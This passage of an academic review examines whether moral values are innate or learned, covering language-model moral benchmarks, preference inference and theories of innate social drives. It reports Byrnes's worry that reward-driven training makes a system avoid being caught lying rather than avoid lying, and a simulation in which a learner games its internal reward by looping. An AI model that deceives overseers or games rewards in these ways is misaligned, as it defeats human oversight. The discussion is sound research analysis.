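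People might inherit learning biases rather than moral rules, such as a tendency to expect rules against acting or to assume that a rule applies to everyone. Nichols's experiments make this the most interesting of the three claims for the comparison with grammar. Learners need some expectation to generalise from one or two reprimands, but it is still unclear whether that expectation is specific to morality and whether children acquire it from earlier rules.

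Knowing a value means being able to predict or say what people judge right, while holding it also means being guided by it in action, even under pressure. A child could work out every rule of her community without caring about any of them. *Two Theories About the Cognitive Architecture Underlying Morality* (2008) sketches a model by Chandra Sripada and Stephen Stich in which the system that acquires norms also produces motives to comply with them and to punish people who don't. Nichols prefers a more general explanation in *Rational Rules*, where he argues that representing a rule brings some motivation to follow it because people are built to follow rules of all kinds.

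Prinz puts emotions at the centre of moral learning, and his main evidence comes from psychopaths. They have normal intelligence but little fear, sadness or guilt, and they can talk about morality without seeming to grasp it. This looks partly like knowing values without holding them. But in one study, psychopaths failed to distinguish moral rules from conventions, so a lack of feeling may impair what people know about morality as well as whether they act on it.

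The poverty-of-the-stimulus argument is about knowledge, so it concerns the first two claims but can't settle the one about motivation. Even if children had ample evidence of every rule, that would explain how they know the rules but not why they mind breaking them.

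## Moral judgement in models trained on text

Before post-training, anything a language model learns about morality comes from text written by people. Unlike most children, it has no parents to scold it and no playmates.

### A moral direction in BERT

BERT, which Google released in 2018, learned from English books and Wikipedia by guessing hidden words. It turns a sentence into a list of numbers, which researchers can treat as a point in a space with hundreds of dimensions. In *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases*, Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2021) looked for a direction in that space that separates good acts from bad ones. They put verbs such as *steal*, *lie*, *love* and *help* into questions such as *Should I lie?* and calculated the direction along which the points differed most. Harmful acts lay towards one end. They could then score any other phrase by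 its position along this direction, and *killing people* scored −1.

To check whether the scores were meaningful, the researchers put such yes-or-no questions to 29 students and 234 people online. The answers to each question were placed on a scale from −1, if everyone said no, to 1, if everyone said yes.

| Phrase | BERT | Students | Online participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killing people | −1.0 | −1.0 | −0.8 |
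| Killing time | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Helping old people | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Helping a thief | −0.2 | −0.7 | −0.6 |
| Eating meat | −0.6 | 0.0 | 0.8 |

Across all the questions, BERT's scores correlated with the students' answers at 0.78 and with the online participants' at 0.79. BERT scored killing people and killing time differently, which shows that it wasn't just reacting to the verb, but its score for eating meat didn't match most people's view.

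They also tried 966 pairs of sentences from ETHICS, a benchmark that Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) published in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*. Only one sentence in each pair describes acceptable conduct. For example, someone hides as part of a game of hide and seek in one sentence, and because a partner is angry about an affair in the other. These pairs are a moral counterpart of the minimal pairs in grammar tests. BERT's score favoured the acceptable sentence 84% of the time, although it had no training on such pairs.

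However, the researchers had chosen the verbs from lists that earlier work had sorted into positive, neutral and negative. When they started from random verbs, the resulting direction correlated only moderately with people's answers, or not at all. So BERT's representations contained the moral information, but finding it depended on people's earlier judgements of which verbs were positive or negative.

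### Delphi and the moral textbook

In the same year, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021), mostly at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, argued in *Can Machines Learn Morality?* that models needed much more help than this. They trained a system called Delphi on 1.7 million judgements of everyday situations made by paid online workers. They called this collection, the Commonsense Norm Bank, a moral textbook. Delphi learned to classify killing a bear as wrong, killing one to save a child as okay, and killing one to please a child as wrong.

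Delphi matched crowdworkers' verdicts 92.8% of the time on situations it had not seen, compared with 60.2% for GPT-3. Jiang and colleagues concluded that models trained on web text lack a moral sense and that people have to teach them one explicitly.

The gap may have arisen partly because Delphi had been trained on judgements in the same format as the test, while GPT-3 had to infer what sort of answer the researchers wanted. *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), the published version, reported that GPT-3 rose to 82.8% when its prompt included example judgements. A prompt holds too few examples to teach morality, so GPT-3 must already have learned most of what it needed. Delphi itself reached 86.9% with only 0.1% of the training examples (roughly 1,700 judgements), and GPT-4 scored 79.5% without examples. The researchers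 still held that scale and general post-training are not enough to *fully* predict people's moral judgements, which is a weaker claim than the one they made in 2021.

The last ten points or so may reflect the people who supplied the answers more than morality in general. These were mostly educated white Americans, and the Norm Bank includes etiquette as well as ethics. Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır (2022), in *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?*, adapted standard psychological questionnaires for Delphi. It ranked personal autonomy above community and religion, and care and fairness above loyalty, authority and purity, as young and liberal Americans tend to do. Delphi also agreed with every statement that everybody's welfare counts equally, and rejected every statement that it can be right to harm someone for the greater good. So explicit teaching raised Delphi's score and also gave it the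 outlook of the people who supplied the answers.

### Labels without a teacher

If a model has already learned moral distinctions from text, a good enough method should bring them out without any human labels. Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, tried this with four base models, which are models that have been through pretraining but not post-training. They used a method called internal coherence maximisation, which other researchers had published in 2025. The model gets a large set of claims, such as "What I did was clearly wrong" after a description of feeding a neighbour's dog expired meat, and has to mark each one true or false. The method searches for the set of answers that fit together best:

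1. The program gives random labels to a few of the claims.
2. It picks a claim and has the model propose a label, using the claims labelled so far as examples.
3. It resolves contradictions, such as marking both "A is more pleasant than B" and "B is more pleasant than A" as true.
4. It scores the whole set. The score is high if the model could predict each label from all the others, and contradictions lower it.
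5. It keeps the new label if the score improves. Occasionally it keeps one that lowers the score, so that the search doesn't get stuck. Then it returns to the second step.

At no point does anyone tell the model which claims are true. The researchers then compare the finished labels with people's.

On a sample of 2,024 claims from the Norm Bank, the smallest Llama model did barely better than chance when asked directly. With the coherence method, all four models agreed with people at least 81% of the time. They beat their own post-trained chat versions and matched or beat models fine-tuned on people's answers.

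The base models also did well on most of ETHICS. Hendrycks and colleagues collected more than 130,000 scenarios for this benchmark from English speakers in the United States, Canada and Great Britain, and discarded those on which people disagreed. Alizadeh and colleagues used four of its five areas. The table gives the base models' accuracy when simply asked and with the coherence method.

| Area | Example of a question | Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | Llama 3.1, 70 billion | Mistral, 7 billion |
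|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense | Was this act clearly wrong? | 65% → 86% | – | 67% → 96% |
| Duty and justice | Is this a reasonable excuse, or a reasonable claim to deserve something? | about 58% → 80% | under 80% → 94% | – |
| Utilitarianism | Which of two experiences is more pleasant? | 52% → 60% | 76% → 82% | 49% → 60% |

The utilitarian task was the hardest for every model. Alizadeh and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of weighing consequences, but the task only requires models to predict which of two experiences most people would prefer, which is simpler and perhaps less moral.

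These results seriously weaken the claim that moral knowledge requires a textbook. But "without supervision" means only that no labels were used, and the models' training text was full of human verdicts. Some of the ETHICS scenarios come from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and strangers vote on who was in the wrong. ETHICS had been public for about four years when these models came out, so their training text may have included some of the test items with the answers. Mistral's 96% is a reason to take this possibility seriously, because it is higher than the 93.9% agreement with the official labels that Hendrycks and colleagues found when people in India answered the commonsense questions.

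The researchers also tested for social bias by combining 213 groups of people with 38 human rights, in claims such as "women have the right to equal pay". The base models gave the wrong answer in 12.0% of cases, their chat versions in 9.9%, and the coherence method in 4.1%. The errors fell sharply when the claims were about what rights people *should* have. The errors are partly a fault of the test, since denying that people from North Korea have the right to leave their country may be an accurate description of North Korea.

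### Moral foundations inside the network

Correct answers don't show how a model arrives at them. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) examined the internal activity of 14 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, half base and half post-trained. They worked with Moral Foundations Theory, whose five categories Ramezani and colleagues used to count moral words in children's conversations.

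For each foundation, they recorded a model's activity while it processed short scenarios about, say, betrayal, and subtracted its average activity on scenarios about the other foundations. The difference is a direction, much like the one in BERT. They then tested the directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation, without showing the models the labels, and the directions separated the posts in line with those labels. This structure was already in the base models, and post-training changed only parts of it.

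Adding these directions to a model's activity while it was running, as in the intervention studies on grammar, shifted its moral answers as predicted. This shows that the model uses this information.

The experiment measures whether a model can identify the kind of moral issue a text raises, which is easier than judging who is right. A post can be about betrayal and still defend the traitor. Yu and colleagues also suggest that the separate directions support theories that human morality has several foundations over theories that reduce it to harm. This inference is weak because people use different words for disloyalty and cruelty whatever the underlying psychology, and a model trained on text would separate the two for that reason alone.

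### A child-sized test

All these models trained on far more text than a child hears. The BabyLM Challenge produced what seems to be the only moral test of a child-sized model. Proskurina, Metzler and Velcin (2023), in *Mini Minds*, trained two small networks on 10 million words and tested them on ETHICS. They fine-tuned the first, Bebeshka, on labelled examples from each task. The second, Zlata, only got 15 examples in its prompt. They report that these tiny models generally outperform much larger ones:

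| Model | Justice | Duty | Virtue | Utilitarianism | Commonsense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bebeshka (10 million words, fine-tuned) | 64.6% | 71.4% | 74.1% | 69.0% | – |
| Zlata (10 million words, 15 examples) | 50.7% | 49.6% | 72.0% | 50.3% | 53.3% |
| GPT-3 (a few examples) | 15.2% | 15.9% | 18.2% | 73.7% | 73.3% |
| RoBERTa-large (fine-tuned) | 56.7% | 60.3% | 53.0% | 79.5% | 90.4% |

A network trained on 10 million words is very unlikely to know four times as much about justice as GPT-3. The lower two rows come from Hendrycks and colleagues, who grouped related questions in the first three tasks and gave credit only if a model answered the whole group correctly. Guessing on justice and duty earns 6.3% on this stricter measure, the one-in-sixteen chance of getting four yes/no questions right. Zlata's scores of about 50% look like the result of guessing on single questions, so Proskurina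 and colleagues almost certainly scored each question separately.

If a model's errors are independent, GPT-3's 15.2% on groups of four corresponds to about 62% on single questions, and RoBERTa-large's 56.7% to about 87%. On that rough estimate, Bebeshka is level with GPT-3 on justice and far behind RoBERTa-large, a larger relative of BERT. Bebeshka also had the advantage of fine-tuning, for which ETHICS supplies between 14,000 and 28,000 labelled items per task, while GPT-3 saw only the few examples in its prompt.

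In the virtue task, the models decide whether a trait such as *honest* fits a character. Only one trait in five does, so a program that always answered "no" would be right 80% of the time. Both small models score lower. Bebeshka could still have learned something that this score doesn't reflect, because its training penalised some errors more heavily than others, which may have made it answer "yes" more often.

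Both papers measured utilitarianism in the same way. Here Bebeshka scores 69.0%, hardly better than the 67.9% that Hendrycks and colleagues got from a simple program that averages the meanings of the words in a sentence and ignores their order. (Those word meanings came from 840 billion words of text, so the program had its own unfair advantage.)

A network can learn to recognise some moral judgements after reading 10 million words and then studying thousands of labelled answers. This result is little evidence of what it learned from the 10 million words alone. Zlata is a closer test of that, and it scored at chance on three tasks and near chance on a fourth. But Zlata is very small, and small models are generally bad at learning a task from a prompt, so its failure doesn't show that the input was too poor. Researchers could get a better answer by comparing the probabilities of paired sentences,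 as in the grammar tests, and by repeating the test on corpora of 10, 50 and 100 million words.

### Finding the facts that matter

Even for large models, benchmarks like ETHICS test only part of moral judgement. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) point out in *Discerning What Matters* that whoever writes a moral test question has already chosen the relevant facts, left out the rest, and described what remains with words like *steal* and *lie*. Their own first experiment used such questions. In one, a graffiti project has to cover up murals "as a means" to its goal, whereas a child has to work out for herself whether a harm is a means or a side effect.

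The experiment compared six models with ordinary people on 12 published scenarios. Each respondent had to identify the morally relevant features, weigh them, give reasons, reach a conclusion and list any further information needed. Then 590 other people compared answers in pairs. No model did significantly worse than the human respondents on any of the five skills, and several did better. OpenAI's GPT-4o had the largest lead at identifying relevant features, where its estimated advantage implies it would win about 58% of comparisons with a human answer.

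For the second experiment, the researchers wrote 12 new scenarios that avoided morally loaded words and buried the relevant facts among irrelevant ones. They also added answers from professional philosophers. This time, three of the models were significantly worse than ordinary people at identifying what mattered. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did worst, and would win about 41% of comparisons. GPT-4o, OpenAI's o1 and Llama 3.3 were neither better nor worse than people. None of the models differed significantly from people in giving reasons or drawing conclusions.

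Three things complicate the result. The new scenarios were unpublished as well as cluttered, so the models may have done better in the first experiment because they had seen its scenarios in training. The researchers picked the best of several human answers for each scenario, so the human answers were not typical. The philosophers did no better than anyone else, so either ordinary people are as good at this as specialists, or the people comparing the answers couldn't recognise a better analysis. If they couldn't, the models' scores don't mean much. All six models are also now out of date.

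Seth Lazar, one of the researchers on that study, has since defended the models. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, re-examined MoReBench, a benchmark of 1,000 moral dilemmas. For each dilemma, philosophers had written a checklist of points that a good analysis should make, and the answers of leading models covered only about 60% to 75% of them. Zhu and Lazar objected that writing a checklist and answering a dilemma are different tasks, because nobody puts every consideration into one answer. So they asked the models to write checklists too.

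For a sample of 100 dilemmas, checklists written by Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro contained 83.6% to 89.0% of the philosophers' points. The researchers found that 44% of the philosophers' criteria were more specific than the benchmark's instructions allowed. After two models rewrote these criteria in more general terms, the average score of the models' original answers rose from 70.9% to 89.3%.

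This is good evidence that current models can name most of the considerations that philosophers name, but weaker evidence that they reason well. Mistral 7B, a small model from 2023, wrote checklists that captured 85.7% of the philosophers' points, more than Gemini 2.5 Pro's checklists did, although Mistral's own answers to the dilemmas covered only 54.1%. A long list of things that usually matter, such as honesty, consent and the interests of children, may cover much of any dilemma. Zhu and Lazar could have tested for this by scoring each checklist against a different dilemma. The models also listed more than twice as many points that the philosophers had missed as the philosophers listed that the models had missed, but the largest group of the models' extra points concerned how to present an analysis, such as framing the dilemma evenly. The two sides were about equal on consequences.

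The MoReBench dilemmas are carefully edited, so the reply doesn't address the problem of buried facts. Zhu and Lazar accept that a model could write excellent checklists and still fail in messier settings. They cite a 2026 study by Shaw and colleagues in which irrelevant emotional details shifted models' moral judgements by more than 30%, even in fairly clear cases, so models that recognise good reasons can evidently still be swayed by such details.

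### Why text is such a rich source

Language models learn moral judgements much more easily than the nativist argument suggests, partly because writers comment on bad behaviour constantly but seldom point out ungrammatical sentences. To predict how a story continues after someone steals from a friend, a model has to predict the friend's anger. The text therefore contains the evidence that Dwyer and Mikhail thought children lacked, in quantities that no child could take in. This counts strongly against the idea that no learner could pick up ordinary moral judgements without an innate moral faculty, though whether a child hears enough to do so is still an open question.

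Average scores also don't show which judgements a model has learned. A high average on BLiMP is weak evidence that a model has learned island constraints. ETHICS has the same limitation for the doctrine of double effect, because Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately left out contentious dilemmas. Delphi judged any harm for the greater good to be wrong, which looks a bit like the doctrine, but a system that condemned all harm would give the same answers. To test whether a model can learn the doctrine without being taught it, researchers would need a model that had not been trained on moral philosophy and pairs of cases that differ only in whether the harm is a means or a side effect.

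There is therefore good evidence that models know people's values where people broadly agree and someone has already picked out the relevant facts. The evidence is weaker for situations where the model must pick out those facts itself, and what models know is mostly what English-speaking writers approve of. In all of these tests the model judges somebody else's conduct, and it can pass by predicting what people would say, whether or not it holds the values itself.

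## What evolved drives might supply that text does not

When a language model learns English grammar, the rules it learns shape every sentence it writes. Knowledge of values does not shape its behavior in the same way. A model can predict that people will condemn a lie and still produce one, much as psychopaths can state moral norms without being motivated to follow them.

Training a network to predict text affects its grammar and its values differently. Nearly every character in a crime novel speaks grammatical English, so a network that learns to predict the novel learns to write grammatically whoever is speaking. But the characters have different values, and the network has to predict what both the murderer and the detective would say. Training rewards it for getting both right and doesn't favour either outlook.

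Something else therefore has to make a learner act on the values it knows about. In people, innate drives may do this. These are rewards or aversions, such as pleasure in approval, that the genome sets up and that steer learning during life. Innate assumptions may also help people work out what others want, which is harder than it looks.

### What conduct leaves open

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an observer could infer about a person's preferences from complete knowledge of that person's behavior alone. They model the person as a reward function and a planner. The reward function gives the value, to that person, of each action in each situation. The planner turns those preferences into actions, and includes the person's mistakes, biases and weakness of will.

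Suppose Maya always eats fruit at home and cake at parties, although both are available in both places. At least four explanations fit:

| Explanation | What Maya wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent | Fruit at home, cake at parties | She takes what she values most |
| Perverse | Cake at home, fruit at parties | She takes what she values least |
| Indifferent | Nothing in particular | She follows a fixed habit |
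| Tempted | Fruit everywhere | She takes what she values most, but gives in to cake at parties |

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that explanations of the first three kinds exist for any behaviour. A host who believes the first explanation should serve Maya cake, while one who believes the last should keep it off the table. But all four predict exactly the same choices, so what she does at another party has a likelihood ratio of 1 between any two of them, and watching her for longer won't help. The problem is underdetermination rather than a shortage of data. Without assumptions about her planner, for anything a helper does, there is a reward function that fits her behaviour and makes the helper's loss at least half the worst possible loss.

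The ideal learners that can acquire a grammar from text prefer short explanations, but that preference makes the problem worse here. Any explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce what Maya does. Given a description of her behaviour, a line or two of code turns it into the consistent, perverse or indifferent explanation. The tempted explanation also has to specify when she gives in to temptation. In one experiment on how irrelevant numbers influence decisions, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible account of a real person has to include thousands of such facts, so a learner that prefers short explanations will favour the empty ones. Simplicity also can't distinguish a person's preferences from their exact opposite, because reversing both the reward function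 and the planner takes only two minus signs.

The proof that the empty explanations are short assumes a reasonable programming language, and nobody has precisely defined *reasonable*. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that sensible explanations are always longer, and they support this with examples like the one about chocolate.

People nevertheless constantly judge what others want and when they are being irrational, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some assumptions not learned from observation, and call these normative assumptions. This is a poverty-of-the-stimulus argument about preferences. Like the argument about grammar, it shows that people need a prior, but not that the prior is innate or serves only one purpose. Some of the assumptions probably come from culture, since Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour in systematically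 different ways.

Engineers who want a machine to infer preferences usually build in assumptions about how preferences lead to behaviour. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat every signal a person gives a robot, from a demonstration to switching it off, as a choice that serves the person's reward function. In *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025), a program instead learns how behaviour depends on rewards, using cases where the rewards are already known, though somebody still has to decide what those rewards are.

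### When people give their reasons

Text records what people say about their actions as well as the actions themselves. Maya, who ate cake at a party, may write in her diary that she wishes she had left it alone. If we assume that people mostly mean what they write, this entry is more probable if she was tempted than if she simply likes party cake. The likelihood ratio is then above 1, and more text can settle the question. The assumption is weak but necessary, because writing a diary is also behaviour, and a perverse enough planner could produce the same entry in either case.

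Even ordinary requests carry this kind of evidence. *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (2022) describes a program that inferred people's preferences about price, airline and other features from how they asked for a flight. It could then choose suitable flights for them on other occasions.

How much text helps depends on how well people know their own reasons. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) summarises an influential argument by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson that people explain their judgements with theories about what usually influences such judgements, so the explanations are accurate only when the theories are. People will even explain choices they did not make. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) compared the factors that participants said mattered to them with those that predicted their decisions. Some participants relied on very few factors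 but reported several more as relevant.

Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, tested how well people's own descriptions of their preferences predict their choices. They had 267 Americans choose between two lotteries 13 times and then write instructions for an AI that would choose on their behalf. Claude Opus 4.5 correctly predicted 74% of a person's later choices when given only their earlier choices, and 71% when given only their written instructions. With just two of the person's choices, it did as well as with the instructions. Descriptions written by an AI worked about as well as the full set of choices, so words can carry the information even if people struggle to find the right ones.

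A gap of three points is small, and lotteries are very different from moral questions. On moral questions, text also contains other people's verdicts, which neither choices nor self-reports provide. Novels, letters and advice columns often describe someone as tempted, bullied or deceiving herself. These verdicts record the assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann say nobody can deduce from behaviour alone. A model can learn from them how people interpret one another, wherever people got the assumptions from. Reading therefore greatly reduces the problem of underdetermined preferences, which is serious for a learner that only observes behaviour.

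### Can a genome point to a value?

A learner that knows what people want may still not care about it. If evolution makes people care, the most direct way would be for genes to build circuits that reward certain thoughts, such as the thought of helping a friend. In 2022, the AI researcher Alex Turner argued that genes can't do this for most of the things people value. His argument runs as follows:

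1. People form concepts such as death, family and cheating during their lives.
2. Which neurons come to represent such a concept depends on experience, so their location is not predictable at conception.
3. A circuit that rewards or punishes a thought needs a connection to the neurons that represent it.
4. The genome therefore has no way to specify that connection.
5. The genome can specify connections to the senses, because nerve cells from the eye, for example, are in predictable places. It could build a crude detector of cute faces that triggers a reward.
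6. So evolved rewards are mostly crude, and people learn values such as concern for others from them.

Turner compares the genome to engineers who want an AI to value trees. The trained network will contain some representation of trees, but before training nobody can write a program that will find it.

The second step is the most open to doubt, because brains might develop so regularly that the concept of a person always ends up in roughly the same place relative to the visual areas. Turner answers that people born blind care about others as much as anyone, though their brains are organised very differently. A circuit wired to the usual place would fail in them, so it can't be what makes people care. His estimate of the chance that the genome does reach several interesting kinds of thought has ranged from about 3% to 8%.

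Critics reply that animals pursued food, mates and safety long before large brains evolved. On this view, the genome doesn't have to find the concept of food in the cortex, because it can base learning on older bodily signals such as hunger. Imprinting doesn't require an innate concept of the mother either. A newly hatched gosling needs only a crude detector for a large moving object nearby. At that moment the object is nearly always its mother, and what the gosling learns about her then takes over from the detector. Both replies accept that the innate part is crude, but they weaken the inference that evolution has little control over what anyone ends up valuing, because a crude signal at the right time can reliably lead to a sophisticated attachment.

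### Miller's reply from heritability

The psychologist Geoffrey Miller objected that Turner's view, and the wider "shard theory" of human values that Turner developed with Quintin Pope, revives the idea of the mind as a blank slate. One of his arguments is that natural selection doesn't require access to the inside of a finished organism. Genes that build a slightly better eye can spread without any process that first locates the eye. Miller says Turner's reasoning would imply that spines and retinas couldn't have evolved either.

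This does not answer Turner's third and fourth steps. A retina develops in a predictable place from a predictable starting point, so genes can build it. Selection can only favour a circuit that some genome can build, and Turner claims that no genome can build one that connects to a concept whose location is unpredictable.

Miller's evidence from behaviour genetics is more substantial. Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait within a population that is associated with genetic differences. Miller cites a 2015 review of twin studies that covered 17,804 traits and more than 14 million pairs of twins and found an average heritability of 0.49. The family that people grew up in typically made very little difference. Political, religious and moral attitudes are also moderately heritable. If genes only set up a few basic rewards before birth and experience did the rest, Miller would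 expect heritability to fall with age, but for many traits it rises.

These findings are evidence against the view that upbringing alone determines a person's values, but they don't show that genes specify values directly. A person whose genes make disapproval unusually painful may grow up more conventional in politics and religion without having a brain circuit for either. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, suggests that genetic influence rises with age because people try out many ways of living and keep those that suit their temperament.

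Heritability is also a poor guide to what people have in common. Nearly everyone has two legs for genetic reasons, but the heritability of the number of legs is close to zero because most of the differences come from accidents. An innate concern for others that everybody shared equally would likewise have a heritability of zero. Twins who grow up apart usually still grow up in the same society, so twin studies can't measure how much a culture contributes. Genes probably don't explain why the Ilongot and their neighbours had different views on beheading.

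### Sympathy, approval and the spider

Byrnes accepts that innate rewards are crude and tries to explain how they could produce moral motives. He divides the brain into a learning system and a steering system. The learning system, which includes the cortex, builds a model of the world during life. The steering system, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains circuits that the genome specifies.

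*Social drives 1* (Byrnes, 2025) uses three terms to describe how the two systems interact. An innate drive is a circuit in the steering system. A reward is the signal it sends, so the reward for a hungry mouse is a signal in its brain, not the cheese. A desire is a learned concept that was active just before a reward and now seems good in itself. If the concept stops predicting reward, the brain unlearns the desire.

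He proposes that a single circuit produces four kinds of social reward. Which kind it produces depends on whether the brain classes the other person as a friend or an enemy, and on whether that person is thinking about you:

| | They are not thinking about you | They are thinking about you |
|---|---|---|
| **Friend** | Sympathy: you want them to be happy | Approval: you want them to think well of you |
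| **Enemy** | Schadenfreude: you want them to suffer | Provocation: you want to pick a fight |

Sympathy has to work when the friend is out of sight, so Byrnes needs an answer to Turner's problem. The genome can build a detector for a large spider in view, but not for the belief that a spider is hiding under the bed. If only the sight of spiders triggered a punishment signal, people would soon learn to avoid the signal by closing their eyes. Byrnes suggests that part of the brain learns to predict the signal from the thoughts that usually accompany it, and that these predictions trigger the signal itself. The thought of a hidden spider then becomes unpleasant too, and the fear persists. On this account, a signal that first occurs when a friend is crying in front of you comes to occur when you believe that she is unhappy. The genome doesn't have to specify where in the brain the concept of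 a friend is, because learning connects that concept to the signal.

The approval reward matters most for morality. Once people feel it just from imagining what their friends would say, they follow norms even when nobody is watching and take pride in doing so. The drive doesn't determine the content of the norms. Teenagers copy the customs of slightly older teenagers they admire and ignore those of forty-year-olds, and the same drive could make one child proud of honesty and an Ilongot boy proud of a beheading. Byrnes's theory is therefore compatible with wide moral disagreement, which is a problem for other forms of nativism. It is a version of the claim that people inherit a motive to follow rules rather than the rules themselves.

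One reader objected that approval can explain why people keep punishing those who break norms, but not how the practice began. Nobody would expect approval for punishing a liar unless people already punished liars. Byrnes answered that ordinary anger comes first, because people get angry at anyone who makes their lives worse, and everyone learns that anger is a sign of what a person cares about. Someone who wants to impress an honest friend can then get angry at a liar.

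The theory is detailed but largely untested. Byrnes says the neurons that are supposed to register friend or enemy are not yet known to science. The theory also rests on the idea that the cortex starts out with little innate content, which Miller disputes.

### Why watching people doesn't make you care

Byrnes illustrates the difference between knowing and caring in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025). Suppose you see a man, Ahmed, queue for ice cream and get it. You learn what he wanted, that queueing works, and that nobody minds. If you like ice cream, you may join him, but nothing you have observed makes you want to queue for its own sake. Understanding Ahmed's feelings doesn't make you care about them either, since a hunter may understand very well what an animal wants without caring about the animal. Most people would feel something for Ahmed, such as pity if he looked sad. Byrnes attributes that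 reaction to innate social drives, and argues that people mistake it for a natural result of understanding others.

He doubts that prediction alone could make a brain care about anyone. A brain predicts another person's speech as a pattern of sound, but to speak, it must send commands to its own mouth. People imitate others only when they want to, and if someone you despise takes up skateboarding, that may put you off it.

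A pretrained language model writes the words it predicts. Byrnes concludes that such models pick up human habits and apparent desires from text, and learn decent conduct by imitating people who have innate drives. On his theory, then, a language model doesn't need innate drives to behave well as long as it keeps imitating, because text supplies the results of those drives.

Byrnes worries about training that rewards results. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, he argues that a system which searches for whatever earns the most reward will turn "it's bad to lie" into "it's bad to get caught lying". Humans evolved social instincts that prevent this, and nobody yet knows how to write equivalent ones into a program. A commenter replied that people pursue goals without being ruthless, so a model that starts by closely imitating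 people might keep their way of pursuing goals as its abilities grow. The commenter also pointed out that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding results, makes up a growing share of language-model training. This weakens Byrnes's estimate that imitation accounts for about 99% of what current models can do, but it also makes his worry more pressing.

### Values as part of language

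The machine learning researcher Beren Millidge gives culture a much larger role. In his theory, human values are mainly concepts that the brain learns by predicting language, much as a language model does. People talk about values constantly and use them to judge each other, so these concepts become prominent. Words such as *good* and *right* already have pleasant associations, and concepts that often appear near them acquire the same associations. The cortex also sends signals back to the areas that compute reward, which is how people know not to fear a photograph of a snake. Through these signals, an abstract idea can come to produce rewards.

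Innate rewards matter less on this account because they seldom guide people's choices. Someone who is fed, warm and safe gets little guidance from hunger or pain, and falls back on ideas from the surrounding culture about what one *should* do. Millidge thinks this explains why a book or a conversation can change a person's values. Millidge thinks it also explains why people's opinions on logically unrelated political questions tend to go together, because people hear the opinions together so often that approval of one spreads to the other.

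If he is right, a model trained on human writing should form much the same value concepts as people do, and the evidence from moral benchmarks suggests that it does. But Millidge treats connecting these concepts to behaviour as a separate problem, which training by reward has to solve, and calls it the most uncertain part. His disagreement with Byrnes is narrower than it first appears, since both think that prediction supplies the concepts and reward supplies the motive. Byrnes thinks that people also need specific social drives, while Millidge thinks that ordinary rewards and associations are mostly enough. Millidge sees an advantage in leaving out human drives, since they often conflict with the values people profess.

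Viteri, in *Nature < Nurture for AIs*, goes further and argues that an AI with something like a human childhood would turn out much like a human. Capable networks tend to form the same concepts, such as detectors for curves, because those concepts work. Values are built out of concepts, so Viteri expects them to converge too. He thinks that even octopuses that had invented computers would have reasonably human values, because they would have had to learn to cooperate on a huge scale.

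The argument is weakest in its step from cooperation to human values. Viteri himself mentions a civilisation devoted to making paperclips whose members cooperate perfectly. He also expects that an AI could become powerful before it becomes wise.

Byrnes objected in the comments to the idea of giving an AI a human childhood. A chess program in a loving home would learn only chess. Children play with each other because they have a drive to play, so a program without that drive would not have a human childhood even in the same house. A network trained only to predict what happens around it would learn to say "I'm hungry" when other people are likely to say it. If it had a hunger signal, it would learn to ignore it, because the signal wouldn't help predict what people say. Viteri answered that programmers can shape how an AI interacts with its surroundings without building in right and wrong.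 But the designers would then be supplying what the genome supplies in a child, which is part of Byrnes's point.

### When the caregiver leaves

A drive for approval does not by itself explain why people keep their parents' values after leaving home, because learners normally give up behaviour that no longer earns a reward. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024), in *Value Internalization*, simulated one way values could persist without reward.

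The learner was a small neural network that moved around a grid of 25 squares containing three obstacles and a green goal. It lost 0.045 points for each step forward and gained points only when it reached the goal, where a simulated caregiver gave it 0.4. After 6,000 rounds the caregiver left. An ordinary learner soon stopped reaching the goal, which makes sense because moving now only lost it points.

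A second learner also trained an internal model to predict the caregiver's reward for each action. After the caregiver left, this model supplied the rewards, and the learner kept reaching the goal as often as one whose caregiver had stayed. Although it had grown up with one obstacle, it also learned on its own to handle grids with five, about as well as a learner that still received the caregiver's rewards.

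In another version, the caregiver rewarded the learner only when a different character reached the goal. A boulder blocked that character's path, and the learner had to carry it away. The learner kept helping after the caregiver left if it had the internal model, but stopped if it did not.

Internalisation failed when the internal model had too little feedback to learn from. With a twelfth of the feedback, the learner found a way to collect internal reward by moving in loops, so its internal rewards rose after the caregiver left while it reached the goal less often. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner also point out that a caregiver who praised the learner for moving the boulder, rather than for the result, might teach it that moving boulders is the goal.

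The simulation shows that a learner can keep acting on a value after the outside reward has ended, and can apply it in new surroundings. It doesn't show where the motive comes from, because the researchers assumed from the start that the caregiver's reward counts for the learner as much as any other, and that assumption takes the place of the innate drive.

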